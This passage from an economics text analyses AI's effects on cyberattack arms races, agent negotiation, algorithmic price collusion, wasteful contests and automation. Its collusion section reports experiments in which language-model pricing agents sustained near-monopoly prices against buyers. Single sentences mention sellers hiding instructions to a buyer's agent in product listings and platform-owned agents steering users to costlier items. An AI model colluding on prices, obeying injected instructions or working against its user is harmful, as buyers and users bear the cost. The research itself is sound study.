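Attackers can also use AI to make a defender's own AI less useful. James Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this by writing the chance q of a break-in through one entry point as

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)].

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, a and d measure how intensively the attacker and defender use it, and s is how much useful threat information the defender can process. The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises as AI makes attacks stronger. The function δ(a), the effectiveness of the defender's AI, falls as attackers learn to evade or overwhelm it. The formula is a version of the ratio form that divided the villages' catch, and it is easier to read in terms of odds:

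q/(1 − q) = [q₀/(1 − q₀)] × h(a)/(1 + δ(a)ds).

Suppose the chance of a break-in starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The defender invests until δds is 3, which cuts the odds to 1 to 16 and the chance to about 6%. An attacker's AI then doubles the strength of attacks, which raises the chance to 11%. If it also cuts the effectiveness of the defender's AI to a third, δds falls to 1 and the chance returns to 20%. Bono calls the share of effectiveness lost, here two thirds, the adversarial discount.

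The attacker gains from weakening defences only if the defender has some, so defensive spending can give attackers more reason to invest in AI. The spending can still help, because the stronger attack would have succeeded a third of the time without any defensive AI.

To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of a little more attacking AI by the effect of a little more defensive AI:

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d).

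Differentiating the logarithm of the odds gives the same ratio and is simpler:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / (h(a)δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a).

The first term comes from stronger attacks and the second from weakened defences. When R is below 1, another unit of defensive AI reduces the chance of a break-in by more than another unit of attacking AI raises it. Both terms grow with d, so a defender's initial advantage shrinks as it invests. The units measure how intensively each side uses AI, not what it costs, so a defender with R below 1 could still fare badly if attacking AI were much cheaper.

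Bono also proves that, under certain conditions on h and δ, there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest. If such an equilibrium exists and there are no others, the arms race settles there from any starting point, though both sides may end up spending heavily.

### Why shared threat information matters

Before either side invests, R equals α/(δ₀s), where α is h′(0) and δ₀ is δ(0). Now suppose an organisation has N entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, but its analysts can process only a fixed amount of information, so each entry point gets s/N. If a fraction γ of what they learn at one entry point also helps at each of the others, the useful information at each becomes (s/N)(1 + γ(N − 1)). The starting ratio is then

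R₀ = αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))].

The table shows R₀ when it would be 0.5 with a single entry point.

| Entry points | No sharing (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, a large organisation's defensive AI has far less effect than the attacker's. With full sharing, the number of entry points no longer affects the ratio. Even weak sharing helps a lot, because when γ is 0.1, R₀ cannot exceed 5 however many entry points there are.

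This result compares the effects of extra AI and does not imply that a large organisation is as safe as a small one. If each entry point has an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is about 10% with ten entry points and 63% with a hundred. The result also depends on the analysts' limited attention. If automated systems could process warnings from every new entry point without neglecting the others, a larger N would not raise R₀ even without sharing. AI could therefore make sharing less important by making warnings easier to process.

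Bono derives these results for a single organisation and treats γ as given, without modelling what it costs to raise. Bono conjectures that when there are many organisations, they will spend too much on private defence, because a better-protected firm partly diverts attackers to its neighbours, and too little on sharing information, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a report on an attack costs a firm 1,000 dollars to prepare and saves each of 100 firms 50 dollars. The report is worth 5,000 dollars to the group but only 50 to the firm that writes it. Economists call something like this a public good, because many can benefit from it at once and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay.

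The argument about too much private defence seems weaker if attacks take very little effort. Locks on one house divert a burglar who has time for only one, but a burglar who can try every house will visit the neighbours anyway. The argument for sharing does not depend on attackers having to choose between targets.

Governments already provide some of this public good. The FBI has published 102 network addresses linked to the recent campaigns, as Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. British officials are developing Cyber Shield, a plan for AI agents to jointly defend against attacks at national scale, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Shared information is most useful when attackers repeat themselves, but analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack. Shared information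 also cannot prevent the first break-in at a shared supplier, which can do a lot of damage, as the break-ins at Japanese service providers showed. Bono notes, however, that the information can help detect what attackers do next.

### A temporary or a lasting shift

Some of the recent rise could be temporary, because attackers are working through flaws that built up over decades. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that also clears away the brush that made it so dangerous. Suppose some software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance x of finding any one of them. If defenders immediately fix what they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, an average of 100x(1 − x). That is 9 flaws when x is 10%, 25 when x is 50%, and 9 again when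 x is 90%. Better searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

The calculation assumes instant repairs and no new flaws. If organisations take months to install updates, or if programmers using AI add flaws faster than others remove them, the gains to attackers could last. Gains from fraud may last even longer, because scammers exploit people's trust rather than a fixed stock of flaws that can be repaired. But warnings can help. Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has notified more than 8,000 people who were falling for cryptocurrency investment scams and reduced losses by more than 500 million dollars, or roughly 60,000 dollars per person, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

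Better data could show whether attackers' advantage is temporary or lasting. Regulators would need to count attacks separately from the reports they generate, and record how old the exploited flaw was and whether a fix was available. If the advantage is temporary, break-ins should fall first at organisations that update promptly, and fewer should involve old flaws. Continued high losses at those organisations, especially through newly written code, would point to a lasting advantage. Data on how much attackers spend and earn would also help, since break-ins could become more common while the profit from each one fell. Surveys that ask people about failed fraud attempts as well as losses would show whether AI makes scams more successful or only more numerous.

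## Exploitation and collusion in markets run by AI agents

People can also lose money in deals they agree to. Exploitation means gaining from a deal the other side accepts only because it knows less, is less able or has no alternative. It differs from theft because the victim consents, and from fraud because the victim gets what the deal promised.

Exploitation is difficult to tell apart from hard bargaining. Suppose an engine cost a dealer 4,000 dollars and a skipper would pay up to 12,000 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off. If she checks other dealers, haggles well and still pays 9,000, the dealer has bargained hard. If she pays 9,000 because she doesn't know that a dealer across town sells the same engine for 6,000, the dealer has exploited her. The test is whether she would still accept the terms if she had the same information and ability as the dealer. Knowledge and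 skill won't help a skipper who can reach only one dealer, so in that case we should also ask whether she would accept if she had somewhere else to go. By this standard, a cartel exploits its buyers, because it leaves them no cheaper seller.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent exploits private information only if the group as a whole ends up worse off. That definition would exclude the skipper's case, since her extra 3,000 dollars goes to the dealer and the group's total stays the same.

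### When one side has the better agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and the two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

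To measure what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, played both sides, buyers got an average discount of 6%. Compared with those deals, buyers who used GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers who used the weak models against it received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, because their costs stayed the same. If a dealer buys something for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14% but profit falls by 70%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect sales of homes.

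Some of the agents' errors cost their users money directly. The smaller of two Qwen models in the main test exceeded its user's budget in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models exceeded the budget in 2% to 3% of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then accepted a price above retail. Agents with more to spend also settled sooner, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap may arise because a deal within a low budget requires a large discount.

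Later models probably make fewer of these errors, but a gap remains if only some people have the best ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market from December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees each had 100 dollars to spend and let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars without consulting the employees, who then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

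For the same item, Opus earned 2.68 dollars more than Haiku as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38. The average price across items was about 20 dollars, so having the weaker agent cost buyers about 12% of the average price. This is far more than in Zhu and colleagues' test, possibly because second-hand goods have no retail price to guide the weaker side.

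The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fairest, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices aggressive sellers asked. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers with more at stake might bargain differently.

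Weak agents can also miss gains from trade, which then go to neither side. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most capable models realised 98.9% of the possible gains, mid-tier models 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%.

### What the other side knows

Huang and colleagues tested how much an agent loses when the other side knows its limit. A supplier with a cost of 40 bargained with a purchaser who would pay up to 120. In some runs, the supplier knew only its own cost. In others, it also had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other suppliers, or the purchaser's exact limit. A second version used a cost of 70 and a limit of 150.

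The supplier did best when it knew the exact limit. It took 56% of the gain in the first version, at a price of about 85, and 68% in the second, at about 124. Equal splits would have meant prices of 80 and 110. Partial information had inconsistent effects. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. When the supplier knew in the second version that the purchaser had no alternative, the two almost never reached a deal, so an information advantage can also hurt the side that has it. With only three runs per condition, though, some of these differences could be due to chance.

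Knowing which model the other side uses might help almost as much as knowing its limit. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. In practice, people usually offer 40% to 50%. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models on the game, with imaginary sums from $10 to $10,000.

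| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Most of these models were small, and their behavior varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of a 10-dollar sum when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Still, most of the models answered consistently when the sum and the type of players stayed the same, so someone who had studied a model could predict the worst terms it would accept.

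Making stingy offers can reduce what a person earns. If people reject any offer below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, someone who followed GPT-5 mini's advice on dividing money with another person would lose about nine tenths of what they could have earned.

### How sellers' agents keep prices high

Sellers can also exploit buyers together, and pricing software can cause this even if nobody agreed to it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put language-model agents in a simulated market with four sellers, whose similar products each cost $1 to make. Suppose there are a million potential buyers. In the competitive equilibrium, every seller charges $1.33 and earns about $80,000 per period. If all four charge $2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about $200,000. But if one cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05, it earns $340,000 and the others each earn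 $80,000.

This is the fishing firms' dilemma again. If the other sellers answer any cut by charging 1.33 forever, the seller that cut its price gains 140,000 once and loses 120,000 in every later period. By the formula from the fishing bay, high prices can last if the weight on the next period is at least

(340 − 200) / (340 − 80) ≈ 0.54.

A period here is the time rivals take to respond, and software shortens it. A firm that gives next year's profit half the weight of this year's would cut its price if rivals needed a year to react, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.54. If they react within a day, its weight on the next period is 0.5^(1/365), or about 0.998, and the cut would be unprofitable.

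In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that algorithms can learn this kind of punishment without being told to collude or exchanging messages. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every trial. The algorithms learned to respond to price cuts by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods. But economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

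Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own profits, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. When the prompt stressed profitability, total profits came close to monopoly levels. When the prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume, the agents set lower prices, but still above the competitive level. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much later model.

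To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so fear of price wars seems to be one cause among several. The agents also followed each other's prices. Under the profit-focused prompt, a one-dollar change in one firm's price was associated with a change of about 10 cents in the other's next price. This is a mild punishment and is hard to distinguish from ordinary imitation.

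The effect varies a lot between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the profit-focused prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5% of runs. Huang and colleagues let three sellers of identical goods send each other messages, and prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs.

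Lee's results come from four companies' cheapest current models, with reasoning at its lowest setting. In the table, 0% means sellers earned only the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

| Agents setting the four prices | Average price (dollars) | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
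| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents' prices drifted so high that buyers left, so the agents earned little and buyers fared worse than they would have under a well-run cartel. Markets where sellers used different models were not significantly less collusive on average than markets where they all used the same one, so buyers can't rely on sellers' choice of different AI suppliers to prevent collusion. Differences in sellers' patience may protect buyers more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that these differences undermine collusion, because the least patient seller has the most to gain from cutting its price.

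Punishment doesn't explain all of these high prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents responded to a rival's new price cut by cutting their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because few agents kept trying to undercut each other. A more aggressive seller might break such an arrangement. In the mixed markets, the Claude and DeepSeek agents priced slightly below Gemini and earned more than it did. High prices without clear threats are also harder to police. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who studied whether banning threats would keep prices fair, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out" (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025).

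Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station judge demand better, we would expect a lone adopter to gain too.

### What buyers' agents could change

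The pricing experiments used a fixed formula for demand, so no buyer searched for a new seller or asked for a discount. People often settle for the first acceptable offer because comparing prices is tedious. An agent buying for them could check every seller, switch for a small saving and spot misleading offers, which would weaken sellers' power.

Lee's formula gives some idea of how much this could help. If agents make buyers 2.5 times as sensitive to price differences, the competitive price falls from $1.33 to about $1.13. The monopoly price falls only from $2.05 to about $1.93, because an agent that compares four colluding sellers finds four high prices. But sellers also become more tempted to cut prices. If a seller chooses the most profitable cut, the minimum weight that sellers must place on future profits to sustain collusion rises from 0.56 to 0.65. Sellers who react within a day would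 still easily meet that threshold.

Private discounts could hinder collusion more. If buyers' agents bargained with each seller separately and rivals noticed only a quarter of the price cuts, the required weight would be about 0.84 under the earlier formula for imperfect detection, even if buyers were no more sensitive to price. Public price lists make collusion easier, because sellers can use them to watch each other as easily as buyers can use them to search.

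Agents could also help new sellers find customers. When Garra added a third seller to the two-firm market, prices fell below the competitive benchmark under both prompts.

It is less clear whether buyers' agents would detect manipulation. Some of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' test revealed their budgets when the seller asked. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Sellers could also hide instructions to a buyer's agent in a product listing.

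### Who owns the agent

Even an agent that detects every trick won't help the buyer unless it works for the buyer. Suppose a platform offers a free shopping agent and takes 10% of each sale. If the agent picks a jacket for 120 dollars over an equally good one for 100, the platform earns 2 dollars more and the user loses 20. Project Deal suggests that many users would not notice the loss. A more capable agent could make this worse, because it would be better at finding the products that earn the platform more.

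Even if agents serve their users' interests, ordinary buyers may not be able to get good ones. In Project Deal's markets, the average price was 24.18 dollars when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and 18.63 dollars when both sides used Opus, though the items may have differed. Sellers can often justify paying for a better agent because they use it for thousands of sales. A buyer who pays 5 dollars per negotiation for a better agent that saves 2% comes out ahead only on purchases above 250 dollars. Cheap access to strong models would therefore help most with everyday shopping, where buyers have the least reason to pay for a better agent.

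Giving all buyers and sellers good AI agents would reduce exploitation through unequal skill, but it would not by itself stop collusion, because a buyer's agent cannot choose a low price that no seller offers. Buyers would still need independent sellers with a reason to undercut each other, or new sellers able to enter the market.

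## Competition that wastes what it competes for

When sellers undercut each other, buyers gain what the sellers lose, but in some other rivalries nobody gains. If every applicant to a medical school hires a tutor for the entrance exam, scores rise, but the ranking barely changes and the school has the same number of places. Rivalry is self-defeating when each party gains by escalating, relative positions barely change once everyone has escalated, and nobody recovers the money or effort they spent. People in China often call this involution, as when employees work longer and longer hours for the same few promotions. They also use the word for price wars between manufacturers, even though customers benefit from those.

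Competitive spending can be wasteful or useful depending on what it produces, and most real competition is partly each. Two engine makers who both double their research budgets may end up with the same market shares and lower profits, but their customers get better engines. Tutoring makes better doctors if it teaches chemistry, but not if it only teaches students how to guess multiple-choice answers.

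### A prize of fixed size

The two villages fought over their own catch, which shrank as they armed. The prize in a hiring or grant competition usually comes from outside, and its size doesn't depend on how hard people compete. Suppose 100 designers want a contract worth V = 1,000 dollars to whoever gets it. Each can send any number of proposals at a cost of 1 dollar each, and the client is equally likely to pick any of them. A designer who spends x while the others spend Y in total can expect to earn

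Vx / (x + Y) − x.

It pays to spend more until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize:

VY / (x + Y)² = 1.

If n identical rivals all spend x, then Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = (n − 1)V / n².

Together they spend (n − 1)V / n.

| Rivals | Each spends (dollars) | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |
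| 100 | 9.90 | 990 | 0.10 |

If each of the 100 designers sent just one proposal, they would have the same 1% chance of winning and would spend only 100 dollars between them. But a designer who spent 1 more dollar on a second proposal would nearly double that chance, and the increase would be worth almost 10 dollars.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a proposal to 10 cents. Each designer's chance of winning depends only on their share of the proposals, so the cost of a proposal cancels out of the calculation. Each designer still spends 9.90 dollars but sends 99 proposals instead of about 10. The client receives 9,900 proposals instead of 990, and at a minute each, reading them takes 165 hours instead of 16.5. The designers save nothing, and the formula for wasted spending doesn't include the client's extra reading time. If the client accepted only one proposal from each designer, AI would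 cut the designers' total cost from 100 dollars to 10.

Designers spend less when luck matters more. If the contest's decisiveness is m, they spend a total of m(n − 1)V / n, as long as m is at most n / (n − 1). When m is 0.5, the 100 designers spend 495 dollars in total.

Cheaper entry can also attract more competitors, whose spending uses up the savings from AI. Suppose a designer has to spend 10 dollars learning about the client's business before sending a proposal. Designers will join until the average gain, V/n², falls to 10 dollars, which happens when there are ten. Together they spend 900 dollars on proposals and 100 on preparation. If AI cuts the cost of preparation to 10 cents each, 100 designers join and together spend 990 dollars on proposals and 10 on preparation. In both cases the total is 1,000 dollars, the full value of the prize.

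People often spend even more than this. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several laboratory experiments in which players frequently spent more in total than the prize was worth. Overconfidence may partly explain this. In the model in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), players who overestimate what their effort achieves are more likely to enter, and their total spending can exceed the value of the prize.

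### When effort carries information

The client in this example learns nothing from the proposals. In hiring, though, a careful application may show that the applicant is able or really wants the job. Economists call this kind of effort a signal. It works if it takes able people less effort than others to send a strong signal, so that only able people find it worth doing.

Suppose that being thought to have ability θ is worth θ to a worker, and that a signal of strength a costs a/θ. If workers of each ability send a different signal, a(θ), then a slightly stronger signal costs 1/θ more per unit of strength and raises the worker's reward by 1/a′(θ) per unit. Setting these equal gives a′(θ) = θ, so a(θ) = θ²/2, and the signal costs θ/2, half the worker's reward. If AI makes every signal ten times cheaper, the cost becomes a/(10θ) and the same steps give a(θ) = 5θ², so workers send signals ten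 times stronger and still spend θ/2 on them.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, generalise this result. Let β be the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived ability rises by 1%, and σ the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when actual ability rises by 1%. The share of the reward that workers waste is then

β / (β + σ).

The formula doesn't include the size of the reward or the difficulty of the signal. But AI could increase waste by helping weak applicants more than strong ones, which lowers σ. If β is 1 and σ falls from 1 to 0.25, the wasted share rises from 50% to 80%. Waste also rises with more competitors or fewer prizes.

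Some of this waste may be worthwhile, because employers can make better use of workers whose abilities they know. Frankel and Kartik compare a market with signals to one where employers treat everyone as average. When β and σ are both 2, signalling wastes half the reward but still leaves people better off overall if the standard deviation of ability is greater than its mean, which is a very wide spread. When workers are more alike than that, they would do better without the signals.

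### Job applications after ChatGPT

If AI helps everyone write a good application with almost no effort, employers can no longer use applications to tell applicants apart. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap* by comparing jobs posted on Freelancer.com before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People around the world use the website to bid for short contracts. The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

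| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Average length of an application (words) | 89 | 111 |
| Applications an employer considered | About 12 | About 17 |
| Success rate per application (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that applicants together spent about 43 minutes per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after it. This is a rough estimate, because many applications lacked usable timing data and the post-ChatGPT data come only from spring and summer 2024. Still, applicants seem to have used up all the time they saved on each application, and more, by sending extra ones. Employers filled a slightly smaller share of jobs than before.

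Most of the increase came from new applicants. The number of workers who applied rose from 92,000 to 134,000, even though the second period was shorter, while the average worker sent 12.8 applications, up from 10.4. This is closer to the example in which entry is easy than to the one in which the same 100 designers send more proposals. But AI may not have caused all of the increase, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from other reasons more programmers might have looked for work online.

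Galdin and Silbert also had a language model grade how well applications fitted the job, giving most weight to signs that the worker had read the description and understood the task. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about 26 dollars less. By 2024, the same difference in score was worth about 15 dollars. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher, so a well-tailored application no longer showed that the worker had made an effort.

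The researchers simulated the earlier market without written applications to estimate what employers lose when signals disappear. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and a worker's public record revealed little about ability, so employers had few reasons to pay the higher price. Wages fell by 5%. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer had to write applications. The information in the applications therefore seems to have been worth slightly more than the effort of writing them in this market.

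### Places that don't multiply

In academic selection, many people compete for a fixed number of places. In *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, Wang (2025) models research assistants who work for professors at low pay, hoping for a recommendation letter that will get them into a PhD programme. AI makes the assistants more productive, so more of them finish with strong records. If 200 people with strong records apply for 100 places, each has a 50% chance. If AI raises that number to 500, the chance falls to 20%, so assistants can end up worse off even though they produce more.

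The professor's letter also becomes less reliable. An assistant can use AI to produce polished code or a literature review with little thought, and the professor may mistake the result for talent. Wang calls this effort laundering. Wang suggests that professors look at how assistants work as well as what they hand in, ask them to disclose their use of AI, and give short oral exams. These checks would restore some of the letter's reliability, but they would not create more PhD places.

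Wang's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how AI has affected admissions. Academic publishing is an older example of the same pressure. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled while the number of articles they published fell. Acceptance rates dropped from about 15% to 6%, and the average paper became almost three times as long. Some of the extra pages must have made the papers more reliable, so not all of that work was wasted.

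### Firms that automate away their customers

Firms can fall into a similar trap when they replace workers with AI. Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for them. Each firm has 1,000 tasks and pays workers 100 dollars for each. AI can do a task for 40 dollars, so automating it saves 60. The displaced worker finds other income worth 50 dollars and cuts spending on the ten firms' products by 40 dollars, which is 80% of the lost income. The firm that automated the task loses only a tenth of those sales, or 4 dollars, so it gains 56 dollars overall. Its nine rivals lose the other 36 dollars between them.

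Suppose the cost of adapting a task for automation rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to 80 dollars for the hardest. Each firm, deciding alone, will automate until this cost reaches 56 dollars, which covers 70% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full 40 dollars of lost sales and stop at a cost of 20 dollars, which covers 25% of their tasks.

In general, let s be the saving from automating a task, ℓ the sales lost across all firms, k the cost of adapting the hardest task and N the number of firms. The share of tasks that firms automate is

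(s − ℓ/N) / k if each decides alone, and (s − ℓ) / k if they decide together.

When all ten firms automate 70% of their tasks, each saves $42,000 but spends $19,600 on adapting the work and loses $28,000 in sales. That leaves it $5,600 worse off than if nobody had automated anything. If they all automated 25%, each would be $2,500 better off than with no automation. Workers also lose more income at 70% than at 25%, so the extra automation hurts both workers and owners. But a firm that kept all its workers while the other nine automated 70% of their tasks would do even worse, because it would lose $25,200 in sales and save nothing.

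More competition makes excessive automation worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes. A single firm would automate 25% of its tasks, two firms 50% and a hundred firms 74.5%. Cheaper AI raises the share that firms choose alone and the share they would choose together by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. AI that produces more per task can widen the gap, because each firm also automates to win customers from the others. When all of them do this, their market shares don't change.

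### Why deals and transfers fall short

A firm and its workers could agree on severance pay. If each displaced worker got 25 dollars, lost sales would fall from 40 dollars to 20 and the gap would halve. But the rivals who lose the remaining sales would have no part in the deal.

An agreement between firms would have to include nearly all of them. If five of the ten firms cooperated, they would cut automation to 50%, while the other five would stay at 70%. Even if all ten joined, each would gain by secretly automating more, and its rivals couldn't easily see how much of its internal work AI does. The threat of future punishment, which sustained cooperation in the fishing bay, is weaker here because firms may not be able to reverse automation once they have paid for it.

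A universal basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but it would not change how much firms automate. Everyone gets the same payment whether or not a firm automates, so the firm still gains 56 dollars from replacing a worker. A tax on profits would not change it either, because if the government takes a quarter of all profits, the choice that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it. Wage insurance and retraining do more, because they replace part of the income that displaced workers would have spent.

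In this model, the only policy that closes the gap completely is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on other firms:

ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 36 dollars in the example.

A firm then gains 60 − 36 − 4 = 20 dollars from automating a task, so it stops automating at 25%. The tax costs each firm 9,000 dollars. If the government returns the money to firms in equal amounts, each keeps the 2,500-dollar gain from cooperating. If the money goes to displaced workers instead, each firm is 6,500 dollars worse off than with no automation, before counting what those workers spend. Firms might therefore oppose the tax even though it solves their common problem. The government would also need to know how many tasks each firm has automated, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records.

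The right tax depends on which harm it is meant to correct, so a different model can favour a different tax. Afrouzi and Blanco (2026) study an economy in which people learn by doing tasks before they become managers, so automation can reduce the skills of future managers. In their model, the best policy taxes the profits from automation and subsidises spending on maintaining the frontier of tasks.

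### Objections to the automation tax

The argument for the tax assumes that displaced workers lose income. If they quickly found jobs that paid as well, ℓ would be zero and firms would automate the right amount. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to their rivals, and a subsidy would make more sense than a tax. Many earlier waves of automation eventually led to better-paid work, but displaced workers often earned less for years.

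The evidence so far is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes US payroll data in which employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen since the release of ChatGPT, while employment among older workers in the same occupations has stayed fairly stable or grown. This is a warning about entry-level jobs, but it doesn't show that firms are hurting themselves. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be better evidence of that, especially in industries with many small firms, because cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits.

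Lower spending also tends to reduce prices. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues this against a popular scenario in which layoffs and falling demand worsen each other without limit: "There is a natural brake. It's called prices." A firm would still not bear the losses it causes its rivals, so it would still have a reason to automate too much. But lower prices make the harm smaller than it appears in the firms' accounts, because customers can buy more with each dollar. A central bank could also cut interest rates to replace the lost spending, and if it kept everyone employed, automation could lead to a boom.

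The model also covers only one sector in a closed economy. Displaced workers cut their spending across all sectors, so the total loss may be larger and each industry may bear even less of the loss it causes. Trade makes the tax harder to apply, because firms may move work from a country that charges 36 dollars per automated task to one that charges nothing. Governments could agree on a common tax or charge it on imports, as some do for carbon, but it would be difficult to measure the automation behind an imported product. The case for some correction is stronger than the case for any particular rate, because the right rate depends heavily on how soon displaced workers find comparable pay.

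### When escalation hurts every competitor

Escalation can hurt everyone even without a prize to fight over. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models people who work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. Each person can do their part themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. The researchers assume that AI's work gets worse as more people use it, because developers train later models on its output.

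In one example, two people make a product that is worth 4.5 to each of them if both do the work themselves, which takes each of them 2 in effort. Using AI takes only 1.5, but the value of an AI-made product falls from 4.5 towards 2.5 as use spreads. People switch to AI until half of them use it and an AI-made product is worth 3.5. At that point, using AI for one person's half of the work saves that person 0.5 in effort but lowers the product's value by 0.5, so nobody gains by changing. The average payoff is 2.25, compared with 2.5 before AI existed. If AI's work deteriorated only a fifth as fast, everyone would use it and be better off. Developers can slow the deterioration by filtering their training data, and models have so far kept improving as AI-written text has spread.

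Rivals for a prize all lose when their extra spending adds less to the prize than it costs and barely changes their chances of winning. They keep escalating only if each would gain by doing so alone. If moving faster also raises the risk of a disaster, as it might in a race to build powerful AI, they can lose far more than the prize.

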